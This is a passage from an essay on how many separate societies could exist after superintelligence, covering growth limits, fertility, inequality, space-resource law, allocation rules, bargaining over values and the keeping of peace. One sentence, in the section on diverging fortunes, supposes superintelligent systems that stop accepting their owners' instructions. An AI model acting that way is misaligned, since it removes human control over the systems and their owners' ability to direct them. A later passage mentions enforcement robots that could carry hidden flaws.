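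Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) argues that the owners of energy, water and customers' attention will profit. The water shortage would be the shortest-lived of these shortages, since plentiful energy would end it. On land, Fair Observer cites Henry George's 1879 argument that landowners captured the gains from railways and factories as rent because the supply of land was fixed. Space habitats would weaken that argument by adding floor space, but the supply of land in central Paris would still be fixed.

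Of these goods, only energy and land limit the number of societies, and the formula already has rows for both. The others affect daily life, and each new society has its own teachers, singers and listeners.

### A population that keeps growing

The time a population takes to grow from P₀ to P₁ is

t = ln(P₁ / P₀) / ln(1 + g)

where g is the growth in each period. Starting from 10^10 people, slightly more than are alive now, growth of 1 per cent a year reaches 10^16 in 13.8 ÷ 0.00995, or about 1,400 years. Minds that copied themselves once a month would need 20 months.

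| Growth | To 120 billion (the Earth's heat limit) | To 2.4 × 10^15 (the asteroid belt) | To 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 2,500 years | 12,400 years | 13,800 years |
| 1% a year | 250 years | 1,250 years | 1,400 years |
| Doubling every year | 3.6 years | 18 years | 20 years |
| Doubling every month | 3.6 months | 18 months | 20 months |

The last row assumes that the computers already exist. Copied minds can't multiply faster than the hardware they run on, so if factories double their output about once a year, the second-to-last row is the realistic limit.

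The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known argument that growth must end. In *Limits to growth* (Hanson, 2009), he noted that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years. Ten thousand years at that rate is 667 doublings, which would multiply the economy by 10^200. Our galaxy, which holds most of the matter within a million light-years, has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. In *The future of growth*, Vinding (2017) points out that after only three thousand years each atom would already have to support one such person.

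One objection to treating the number of atoms as a limit on growth is that value doesn't need atoms. In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan imagined a universe containing one person and one perfect virtual-reality machine, and asked why that person's standard of living shouldn't count as infinite. Robin Hanson doubted that people would value virtual experiences anywhere near that highly. Karnofsky's *This can't go on* makes an argument similar to Hanson's. In the discussion of it, a reader proposed that the true limit is the amount of information that matter and energy can hold. Others calculated that growth of 2 per cent a year would reach that limit for the Earth within about 8,700 years and for the galaxy within about 12,400. Karnofsky conceded that the atom comparison helps intuition but isn't a proof.

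Caplan's objection may show that satisfaction can keep growing, but the number of societies would still be limited, because even a happy person in virtual reality needs a body or a computer. Virtual reality could raise that limit by reducing the matter each person wants to the minimum needed to stay alive.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* makes the same kind of argument about energy. If demand grows at a steady rate r, it reaches any limit after

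t = k / r

where k, for a limit on power, is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present demand. The logarithm makes enormous limits arrive surprisingly soon. The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much power as people now use, but k is only 30.6.

| Limit | Years at 1% growth | At 3% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 910 | 300 | 60 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to boiling point | 1,000 | 330 | 67 |
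| Fusion uses up the deuterium in the oceans | 1,900 | 680 | 150 |
| All the Sun's light | 3,100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Settlement would have to outrun light | 4,400 | 1,300 | 240 |

The last row follows from geometry. If the edge of a settled sphere moves outward at the speed of light, the sphere's volume grows by a fraction 3/X each year, where X is its radius in light-years. Growth is less than 15 per cent a year once the radius passes 20 light-years, and less than 1 per cent once it passes 300.

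The 15 per cent column is misleading because it applies the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use to the whole world's energy demand. AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, roughly a four-hundredth of all energy. At 15 per cent a year, AI would need about 40 years to match today's total demand, so the boiling point would be about 107 years away, not 67. The paper also lists reasons for growth to slow much earlier, including rising electricity prices and more efficient computing. It doesn't model population.

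### Why people might not fill the room

Human populations don't always grow to the limit of their resources. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), the historian Bret Devereaux explains that Thomas Malthus was writing just as Britain's death rate began to fall while its birth rate stayed high. Each society that has had the resulting population surge has had it only once, and the surge ends when births fall too. World population will probably peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, a number that farmers can already feed. Women in more than half of all countries now have too few children to replace the population, and in South Korea the average in 2024 was about 0.75. Trammell cites research suggesting that parents' time is a large part of the reason, because raising a child is about as enjoyable as it ever was while other ways to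 spend the time keep improving. If so, abundance would push birth rates down further.

Hanson answers that faster-growing groups come to outnumber the rest, so averages don't matter in the long run. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2009), he expects such groups to double at least every century if people are free to choose how many children they have and the wish for many is partly inherited. If the economy doubles more slowly than that, income per person falls until people can't afford more children. The Amish are one fast-growing group, with about 400,000 people in North America and a population that doubles roughly every twenty years. At that rate, and with enough room, they would pass 10^16 in about 700 years.

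Caplan agreed with Hanson about flesh-and-blood lives but thought the result less grim than it sounds. People who prefer small families could leave their children land and capital, and their descendants would become a smaller share of the population without dying out. "Subsistence" would mean only that the average person could afford two children, and that person might still have excellent art and entertainment. One of his readers replied that a poor majority would probably vote to redistribute the land.

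Whether large families persist also depends on upbringing. The Amish population grows because most of their children stay, and if most left, the growth would stop within a generation. Unenumerated's *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) suggests that culture may change faster than genes and keep overcoming inherited tendencies, but it adds that ideas also compete and that computerised minds might evolve as fast as culture. The fertility evidence doesn't apply to such minds, because copying one takes no pregnancy or years of childcare.

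Population growth also has a benefit that superintelligence might remove. In *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc weigh the extra ideas that more people produce against having fewer natural resources per person. If AI produced nearly all new ideas, an additional person would contribute few but still need a share of the resources.

Resources can support just as many societies if the population grows, but the places fill sooner, and people who later want to found a society may find no unclaimed material. A society that kept to its allotment could maintain its standard of living only by limiting its population.

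### Wants without a ceiling

Most wants have a limit. Trammell imagines people with warehouses full of luxury cars, clothes and fresh food, and argues that anyone who likes concerts even slightly would prefer one ticket to doubling everything in the warehouse. Economists call such preferences diminishing, because each further unit of resources is worth less to the person than the last. People with linear preferences value each further unit as much as the one before, so they would always want more.

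Trammell's example is a utilitarian who wants as much happiness in the world as possible and can turn resources into happy artificial minds. Suppose she has K units of resources and spends c of them on herself. Leaving out the human services in his version, her satisfaction is

U = 10 × (1 − e^(−c)) + α × (K − c)

where α is how much she values each unit spent on creating minds. She spends on herself until another unit would add less than α, which happens when c = ln(10/α). If α is 0.1, that is about 4.6 units. With 10 units she keeps 4.6 and gives 5.4 to the minds. With a million, she still keeps 4.6, and the remaining 999,995 all go to the minds. She has every comfort she wants and is as eager for the next unit as she was for the tenth.

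Trammell thinks some people might be nearly as hard to satisfy in other ways. They might want ever longer lives, research into goods that don't yet exist, or changes to their brains that let them feel more at once. The desire to outdo others is also insatiable, though producing more doesn't help people satisfy it.

Linear preferences, where a person values each extra unit of something as much as the last, could reduce the number of societies by far more than holy places or rank would. Someone who wanted the largest possible monument would leave no room in the asteroid belt for towns, though someone who wanted as many flourishing towns as possible would fill it with them. If monument builders owned a tenth of the belt, it would hold 216 billion towns of 10,000 people instead of 240 billion. If they owned nearly all of it, the other figures here would hardly matter. Trammell expects wealth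 to concentrate over time among people who compete by investing it, and a person who always wants more has a strong reason to invest.

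## Who would get the resources, and could a division satisfy everyone?

The asteroid belt could hold 240 billion towns of 10,000 people, but a group that wanted to build a town would still have to get the rock and the machines. The formula for N assumes that anyone may use each resource. If a few people own the resources, N is the most societies they could permit, and they may permit far fewer.

In the past, founders without money could offer investors their labour instead. London merchants financed the Mayflower's voyage in 1620, and in return the settlers promised seven years' labour to a joint company, which credited everyone aged sixteen or over with a £10 share. After superintelligence no investor would want such a promise, since machines would do the work for less.

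Founders would need very little of the total, though. At 1,000 tonnes each, housing all 8 billion people alive today in space would take about three millionths of the asteroid belt. If a few owners kept 99 per cent of the belt and everyone else divided the rest equally, each person would have 3 million tonnes, enough to house 3,000 people. Very unequal ownership could leave room for billions of societies. It would not if the owners kept practically everything, or if they lent rock only to people who agreed to obey them, because a town governed by its landlord is not a separate society.

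### When owners no longer need workers

Work gives people influence as well as wages. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states build schools and roads largely because productive citizens pay more tax, and that companies treat skilled workers well because they could leave. If AI did the work, the income would go to whoever owned the AI, and neither governments nor companies would profit from looking after anybody else. Money would also buy talent more easily. Today a rich investor struggles to recognise rare talent and can't always buy it, which gives gifted people from poor families a way up. An investor with enough chips could instead run a thousand copies of an AI as good as the best engineer.

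Their main evidence comes from countries whose rulers can rely on oil or mineral revenue instead of taxing their people. Outcomes in these countries vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers in such countries spend according to how threatened they feel. This is worrying because a government with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from its people.

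Norway, the encouraging case, was a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its national fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic avoided the harm. They don't think the bad outcome is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that helps people work instead of replacing them, and governments to strengthen democratic institutions before the change comes.

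Their own evidence suggests that citizens of established democracies would keep a share of the wealth. It is less reassuring for everyone else, since people in Kenya or Bolivia can't vote in the countries where the leading AI companies are. Drago and Laine note that states would find it hard to extend a basic income to foreigners.

### How fortunes could pull apart

So far, when rich people have accumulated more equipment, wages have tended to rise, because workers were needed to run it. In terms of the earlier calculation, σ between labour and capital has been below 1, as most of the 2,419 estimates in one review indicate. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect robots to push σ above 1, since robots could run the extra machines. The wealthy could then accumulate machines without driving down the return on them, and nearly all income would go to the machines'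 owners.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. The poorer half of the population holds about half of its wealth in housing, which would be of little use to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

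They expect it to rise further, because the rich save more and have access to better investments. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10 per cent a year, and one reinvests 90 per cent of its income while the other reinvests 50 per cent. After a century the first fortune would be 42 times the second. If automated factories returned 100 per cent a year, the same gap would open in 16 years. Poor countries would also stop catching up, because their cheap labour is what has attracted investment. In Patel's short summary, the heirs of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors would end up "controlling all the galaxies".

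The essay's proposed remedy is a worldwide tax on capital that rises with wealth. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021) had already argued in *Uneven Growth* that automation increases inequality by raising the incomes of people who own capital. In a later Forethought interview, *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses why inheritance would matter much more once nobody could make a fortune by working.

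Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that it is much easier to explain why owners' share of income would rise than why it would reach 100 per cent. Workers' share would fall to zero only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task, or if the return on capital stayed above what savers demand however much capital there was. A shortage of land would lower the return, and so would rapid progress, because a chip that next year's model makes obsolete has to earn back its price quickly. Owners might therefore end up with 60 or 70 per cent of income, in which case a heavy tax on capital would discourage investment and reduce wages.

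This correction is sound for the decades when people still do useful work. Albrecht's point about land supports his argument but would help founders less, because when rock and sunlight become the scarce inputs, their owners collect the income that machine owners lose. The blogger Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that key assumptions in these debates often go unstated. One is that people would still own the machines. If superintelligent systems stopped accepting their owners' instructions, shares in the companies that built them would be worthless, and taxing them would not help.

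### Can anyone own an asteroid?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, forbids any country to claim the Moon, an asteroid or any other part of space as its territory, even by using or occupying it. It requires countries to use space for the benefit of all, but it doesn't mention mining.

Several countries have passed their own laws to fill that gap. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own, use and sell whatever they extract from an asteroid, while stating that the United States claims no sovereignty over the asteroid. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch without owning the ocean. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of Moon dust from private companies, in one case for a dollar, partly to establish that such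 sales are lawful. More than fifty countries have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which take the same view of mining, but Russia and China have not.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the resources of the Moon and the rest of the solar system, except Earth, to be the common heritage of mankind. It asks its members to set up a shared system for managing those resources once mining becomes feasible. Fewer than twenty countries have joined, and none of them launches its own astronauts.

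The comparison with fishing fails at the scale needed for billions of towns. A company that turned the whole of Ceres into habitats would, in practice, have taken possession of it, and the 1967 treaty sets no limit on how much of a celestial body anyone may remove.

Existing law would also make it hard for a society in space to become independent. A country must authorise and supervise what its citizens do in space, and it keeps legal control over the spacecraft it registers. A town in a habitat would therefore be under the law of a country on Earth. It could still count as a society in the sense used here if that country left it alone, but it could not claim its asteroid as territory. Countries may leave the treaty with a year's notice, so these rules would last only as long as powerful countries wanted them.

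### Rules for dividing the belt

Current national laws come closest to a rule of first claim, under which whoever mines rock owns it. The philosopher John Locke defended this kind of ownership on the condition that the taker leaves "enough and as good" for others. Robert Nozick asked what someone must do to become an owner, and whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would give him ownership of the sea or just waste his juice.

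First claim would reward speed enormously. Suppose two groups send identical self-copying factories to the belt, and each factory doubles its size every year until the rock runs out. A group that starts h years earlier ends up with a share of

2^h / (2^h + 1)

Whoever starts first would get two-thirds of the asteroid belt with a one-year head start, 89 per cent with three years, and 99.9 per cent with ten. Humanity as a whole would gain nothing from the hurry, since the rock would still be there a century later.

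Equal shares would give each person alive today about 300 million tonnes, enough for 30 towns of 10,000 people. If shares go only to people alive on a certain date, everyone born later depends on inheritance. If each new person receives a share, groups that multiply quickly gain at the expense of the rest, and digital people could claim almost everything by copying themselves. People may also sell their shares. In 1992 the Russian government gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply or put them in funds that failed, and within a few years a small number of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry, partly through rigged auctions. Letting people rent out their share but never sell it would prevent this, but it would also stop them from trading the whole share for something they wanted more.

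An auction would give the rock to the highest bidders, who would be the people who want it most only if everyone had similar amounts of money. The use of the proceeds therefore matters more than the bidding. If a government kept them, the rich would get the belt and other people would get whatever that government chose to spend on them. If everyone received an equal part, each person could buy 300 million tonnes at the average price or keep the money. That would combine equal shares with freedom to trade, but an institution would have to run the auction on everyone's behalf. The nearest model is the International Seabed Authority, which manages minerals under the deep ocean for all countries. It was established in 1994 and was still negotiating its mining rules in 2024.

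Dividing ownership of AI companies might be easier than dividing the asteroids. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that ordinary companies develop advanced AI under government oversight, with shares open to investors worldwide. He concedes that this is imperfect, but argues that it would be more practical and inclusive than a secret national project. It relies on existing property and company law, and foreign investors would have a reason to want the project to succeed.

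Even if everyone were allowed to buy shares, many people might own none. In the United States, 42 per cent of people have no stocks, and most of the world's people are much poorer than Americans. Governments could buy shares on their citizens' behalf, as Norway's does. Its fund, worth about $1.7 trillion, owns roughly 1.5 per cent of all listed shares in the world. Not every country could match that, because giving everyone alive as much as the fund holds per Norwegian would take about 22 times the world's listed shares. Dividing today's shares equally would give each person about $14,000, which would become $14 million if their value grew a thousandfold.

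### Does plenty make people share?

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that growth on this scale would remove much of the reason to fight over who gets what. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) imagines two parties who each hold half of everything. If the total is fixed, one can gain only if the other loses. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one side takes 90 per cent of the new total, the other is left with less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold and one side takes 90 per cent, the other still ends up 200 times as rich as before. He calls outcomes in which all parties gain enormously "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied changes that leave nobody worse off.

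The argument depends on diminishing preferences. Drexler measures how well off someone is by the logarithm of what they own,

U = ln Q

so that each doubling is worth the same, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. Sharing a thousandfold increase equally raises each side's U by ln 1,000, or 6.9. Seizing everything adds only another ln 2, about 0.7. If U is linear, taking everything instead of half still doubles the prize.

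The table accounts for the risk that a grab fails. It shows the lowest chance of success at which grabbing everything beats an equal split, assuming that each side starts with 0.5 units and keeps them if its grab fails.

| Total resources grow | Preferences | Gain from an equal split | Gain from taking everything | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Logarithmic | 0.41 | 1.10 | 37% |
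| 1.5 times | Linear | 0.25 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 1,000 times | Logarithmic | 6.9 | 7.6 | 91% |
| 1,000 times | Linear | 499.5 | 999.5 | 50% |

Growth makes both kinds of party more cautious, but the linear one much less so. A real war would probably leave the loser worse off than before, which would raise all four percentages.

Drexler's later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, points out that most people would care much more about doubling an ordinary salary than about doubling a fortune. The logarithm therefore probably exaggerates the appeal of taking everything. The case against taking everything holds only if people weigh the whole increase at once. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and if the parties reopened the question at each one, trying to take everything would be worthwhile at a 50 per cent chance of success, even with logarithmic preferences. Leaders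 would need to believe in the coming growth before it happened, and Drexler said in 2018 that serious policy discussion treated such growth as science fiction. He wanted researchers to draft agreements early, so that governments would have something to adopt when events changed their minds.

Desires for relative position are harder to satisfy. In the talk, Drexler suggested that AI could end poverty while keeping everyone's rank, with billionaires building starships and the world's poor having "only" orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people who care about rank. The essay concedes that people who want power over others are a bigger problem.

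There is also a gap between this argument and the one about ownership, because both of Drexler's parties are strong enough to make a grab risky. Someone who was nearly certain to succeed in taking everything would be past the 91 per cent threshold, and would have a small reason to do it and only conscience to weigh against it. Abundance means that being generous to people who have no money, votes or weapons takes little sacrifice, but it doesn't force anyone to be generous.

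It is hard to judge from present behaviour how generous the owners would be. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of the income their wealth would bring at a 5 per cent return. The same share of the belt would hold 14 billion towns. But the essay warns that great wealth may not make people more altruistic, because they can value each additional unit of resources for themselves as much as the last.

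### Trading between different values

The best chance of satisfying everyone may come from people wanting different things. In a moral trade, people with different values make an exchange that each thinks improves the world. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares strongly about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and neither has to change the other's mind.

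The same idea could apply to galaxies. Suppose most people have ordinary ideas of a good future, with healthy families, interesting work and beautiful places, and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who wrote the essay, suggest that the majority could have the whole Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy that ships can reach. Each side would get a future almost as good as possible by its own standards. On Ord's figures, the majority would get at most one four-billionth of the reachable stars, but they would hardly miss the rest, because the Milky Way has room for 6 × 10^22 towns.

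People may differ in other ways that make trade possible. Some value the solar system because of its history, while others don't mind where their galaxies are. Some want benefits soon, for people alive now, while others are willing to wait. A single use of resources could sometimes satisfy both sides. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create people who are both blissful and wise. According to the essay, superintelligent negotiators would probably find many more such deals than people do now, and enforce contracts that neither side could trust today.

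Gains from trade are likely to be small when both sides have linear preferences and want different uses for the same matter. Similar values can make trade harder. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, nothing they could build would serve both. Either of them could easily trade with Claudia, who cares about the environment. Someone might also threaten to create things the other side hates in order to extract concessions, which could make the world worse than if the two sides had never met.

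Concentrated ownership would also limit trade, because people whose views none of the owners share would have nothing to offer in exchange. Majority rule would limit trade too if the majority banned things that it valued little but a minority valued highly. Still, Forethought concludes that giving even a small fraction of all resources to people whose views are easily satisfied would bring many of them close to the best future they can imagine, while others would give up little.

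An agreement would be easier to reach early, as in Drexler's argument. Someone who still lacks a secure home and good medical care might be content with those and leave the distant stars to others. Once she is rich, she may have only her linear preferences left to bargain over. But an early agreement would bind people before they had thought much about what they wanted.

### Near and far

Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* develops the idea of dividing resources by distance. What Nardo calls mundane values, such as raising children, going to parties and being admired by friends, need only modest amounts of resources, concern the near future and require real physical things. Under exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, there is always more to gain, and it doesn't matter when or where the gains happen. Most people have some of each. Mundane values need resources close to the Earth and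 exotic ones can use distant galaxies, so people could get almost all of what they want under both.

The result would be layered like an onion. At the centre would be the present world without its worst evils, such as extreme poverty and factory farming. Farther out would be layers where people live for centuries, then layers where they redesign their bodies, then layers where they live in simulated worlds. The outermost layers would hold minds that bear no resemblance to ours, or matter arranged to produce as much happiness as physics allows. Nardo prefers this to dividing by time, with the world run according to mundane values for a million years and exotic ones afterwards, because some people's descendants would be alive when the mundane period ended.

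A small bargaining model shows how large the gain could be. Let x be the share of nearby resources that goes to exotic values and y the share of distant ones. The two sides' satisfaction is

U_m = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

U_e = x + 100y

where U_m is for the mundane side and U_e for the exotic side. Each values its favourite kind of resource a hundred times as much as the other kind. If they split everything in half, x and y are both 0.5 and each side scores 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side everything distant, x is 0, y is 1 and each scores 100. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains, chooses exactly this division.

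The gain from trade shrinks if the mundane side starts to want distant galaxies, as people might after long conversations with a superintelligent adviser. The table gives both sides' scores after an equal split and after the best trade, assuming the exotic side's wishes stay the same.

| What the mundane side values | Its score after an equal split | After the trade | Exotic side after an equal split | After the trade |
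|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby 100, distant 1 | 50.5 | 100 | 50.5 | 100 |
| Nearby 100, distant 100 | 100 | 125 | 50.5 | 75 |
| Nearby 1, distant 100 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

In the middle row, the mundane side keeps all the nearby resources and a quarter of the distant ones. In the last row, both sides value everything identically, so their scores always add up to 101 and any trade that helps one side hurts the other. The same happens if both sides mainly want what is nearby, such as a contested holy place.

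Nardo puts the chance of something like a stratified utopia at about 5 per cent, by multiplying four estimates: a 75 per cent chance that resources go to those who value them most, a 50 per cent chance that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence, a 45 per cent chance that these values still favour different things when the division happens, and a 30 per cent chance that the division lasts. Nardo describes the multiplication as naive and the figures as easy to change. The estimate for permanence is the lowest, and raising it to 90 per cent would bring the total to about 15 per cent.

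The 75 per cent for efficient allocation looks generous. Nardo argues that a market, a negotiation, a war and even a dictator with mixed wishes would all tend to produce the same layers. One reader replied that the winner of a war would more probably take everything, which seems right, at least where one side is much stronger. In Nardo's account, both sides would use up their strength defending what they value most, which requires them to be evenly matched. The same reader said that the essay had started from an attractive future and worked backwards to reasons for expecting it, and Nardo accepted this as fair.

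Other objections concern the layout. A reader asked whether people who wanted to live forever, or to replace their bodies with machines, would have to leave the Earth. Nardo thought they plausibly would, unless their neighbours didn't mind them. But someone could want to be a cyborg and still care deeply about living near the historical Earth. Nardo's plan also prevents people in the inner layers from learning about the outer ones, so that ordinary life continues to feel meaningful. In Alexander's archipelago, by contrast, the government teaches every child that leaving is possible. Anyone who thinks that people should choose their society will prefer Alexander's approach.

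The most serious objection was that some people's ideal worlds are disasters by other people's standards. One person may see wild nature as vast suffering that somebody should end, while another would find a world managed entirely by AI a kind of torture. Nardo answered that people with the first view usually care about suffering everywhere, so they would care much more about distant galaxies than about the Earth's forests. The reader was not persuaded, pointing out that people who want to end suffering in nature and people who treasure nature for its own sake both already exist. Nardo thinks few people care only about suffering on Earth, but admitted to having no good answer for such cases.

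## Could many societies live side by side without war or domination?

Dividing the asteroid belt fairly would not keep the peace among the towns built there. Some might attack their neighbours, imprison their own members, or extort concessions by threatening to do things that others hate. A power strong enough to stop them could also take over everyone else.

### One attacker in a billion

Suppose there are 10^11 societies, fewer than half as many as the belt could hold, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance every year of building and using something that could destroy others. The expected number of attacks is

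10^11 × 10^−9 = 100 a year

To keep the chance of even one attack in a century below 1 per cent, each society's chance of attacking in any given year would have to be below one in a quadrillion, and nobody could test whether a government was that reliable.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs are grey rather than black because they need kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, a sheet of glass and a piece of metal had been enough to make one, anyone could have destroyed a city.

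Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so. At one in a million, the 2.4 quadrillion people in a full asteroid belt would include 2.4 billion of them, or one for every hundred towns of 10,000.

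Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way the hypothesis describes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Abundant energy would make the problem harder. A town of 10,000 people using 100 kilowatts each draws a gigawatt. In a year it uses as much energy as a 7.5-megatonne hydrogen bomb releases, about 500 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Machines that can launch vehicles between towns could also launch rocks as weapons.

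The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make humanity less safe. He expects the colonies to be scattered, with no authority above them, and fears that people who learn to steer asteroids away from the Earth will also learn to steer them towards it. According to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, he thinks this system would be "extremely offense dominant", meaning it would be easier to damage others than to defend oneself.

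A critic in The Space Review replies to Deudney that asteroids are far inferior to nuclear bombs as weapons. Deudney also never compares a future with space settlement to one without it. People spread across many places can survive more kinds of disaster than people confined to a planet with thousands of nuclear warheads. That is a good answer to worries about human extinction, but spreading out doesn't make any particular town safer.

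### How far a weapon reaches

The danger to one town depends on how many other societies could attack it, which may be far fewer than the total. If k societies are close enough to reach the town, and each has a yearly probability p of attacking everyone within its reach, the town would face an average of p × k attacks a year. The table uses a p of one in a billion.

| Societies within reach | Attacks one town can expect |
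|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in a million years |
| 1 million | One in a thousand years |
| 1 billion | One a year |
| 100 billion | 100 a year |

If weapons reach only a thousand neighbours, a hundred billion towns are no more dangerous to live among than a thousand.

Distance weakens some weapons, but it offers little protection from anyone who can build a mirror 10 kilometres across. A rock thrown at 10 kilometres a second would reach a town 1,200 kilometres away in two minutes, but it would take more than two years to cross the belt, and its target could see it coming. An infrared laser with a 10-metre mirror would put a town's entire gigawatt of power on a spot 30 centimetres wide at the nearest neighbour. Near the far side of the belt, the spot would be about 200 kilometres wide and the beam thousands of times weaker than sunlight. The 10-kilometre mirror would narrow that distant spot to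 200 metres and make it over a hundred times brighter than sunlight.

Distance offers even less protection against weapons that copy themselves. A hostile machine that builds copies of itself from asteroid rock could spread from town to town, and a malicious program could cross the belt in under two hours. If every town ran the same AI system, one flaw would expose them all. Towns could protect themselves by using different software and inspecting imports, but this would reduce the trade that lets small societies share factories.

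In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi mentions the idea that the geometry or physics of outer space may favour defence. The clearest case is the expansion of the universe, which will eventually put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach. He considers it unclear whether technology will favour defence before then.

The hundred attacks a year would also matter much less if each destroyed only one town. They would kill a million people a year out of a quadrillion, so each person's yearly risk would be one in a billion, compared with roughly one in 18,000 for murder today.

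### Who would keep the peace?

Bostrom's general remedy combines very effective policing inside states with a global institution that can make states comply. As an example of such policing, he imagines everybody wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems check the recordings for suspicious activity and alert officers, who can send police or a drone. At about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output.

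Universal surveillance would leave less room for different kinds of society. Bostrom argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused such surveillance to protect its citizens' privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates. Communities that reject modern devices, as the most conservative Amish do, would have to wear surveillance tags or disappear. He also warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to suppress unusual ways of life. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

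Before *Dark Skies*, Deudney wrote *Bounding Power*, which Cabrera, interviewing him for a research network on world government, describes as a search for a remedy to both anarchy and a very powerful global government. Deudney's remedy is a union whose members restrain one another's power, as in a federal republic. Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* responds to Deudney's fear of interplanetary war and begins with passages by Immanuel Kant and Alexander Hamilton about building constitutions for the distant future. Crawford had proposed a federation of planets in an earlier essay.

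A federation could be strong enough to overpower any one member but not all of them together. Suppose a thousand neighbouring towns each give 1 per cent of their resources to a common guard and keep another 1 per cent for their own defence. The guard then has the resources of ten towns. A town that secretly put half of its resources into weapons would face a guard with twenty times as much. If the guard turned on its members, their combined forces would match it, and they could also stop contributing. But they would have to notice in time and act together, because the guard would win if it could attack them one by one.

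If most weapons reach only nearby towns, most guards could be local too, and no single force would need to control the whole belt. Only self-copying weapons would require rules that cover everyone, and inspectors could look for those without regulating how people live. This is the best reply to the problem of the enforcer, though it works only if inspectors can tell a self-copying weapon from an ordinary factory that builds factories.

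Machines might help enforce agreements. Assadi describes proposals for "treaty bots", robots that rival parties would build together to enforce a treaty without taking orders from either. Another idea is for governments to deposit large sums that they lose if they break an agreement. Assadi also warns that someone working on a treaty bot might hide a flaw in it. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software for checking that objects were real nuclear warheads, with a hidden flaw that would let a country pass off fakes. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object containing very little nuclear material. A critic of that example thinks the trick might have failed in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs about programs, but people could still misunderstand what they had proved.

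### People who can't leave

Nozick's scheme relies on people leaving societies that treat them badly. To leave, an adult has to know of a better society that will accept her and be able to afford the journey, and a young child can do none of this. Nozick acknowledged that somebody must ensure that children learn what alternatives exist, and that their own communities might think this knowledge corrupting.

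Courts have already faced milder versions of this problem. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have heard from the children. Someone raised this way may legally leave the community at eighteen, but with less education than most jobs require and perhaps without her family's support.

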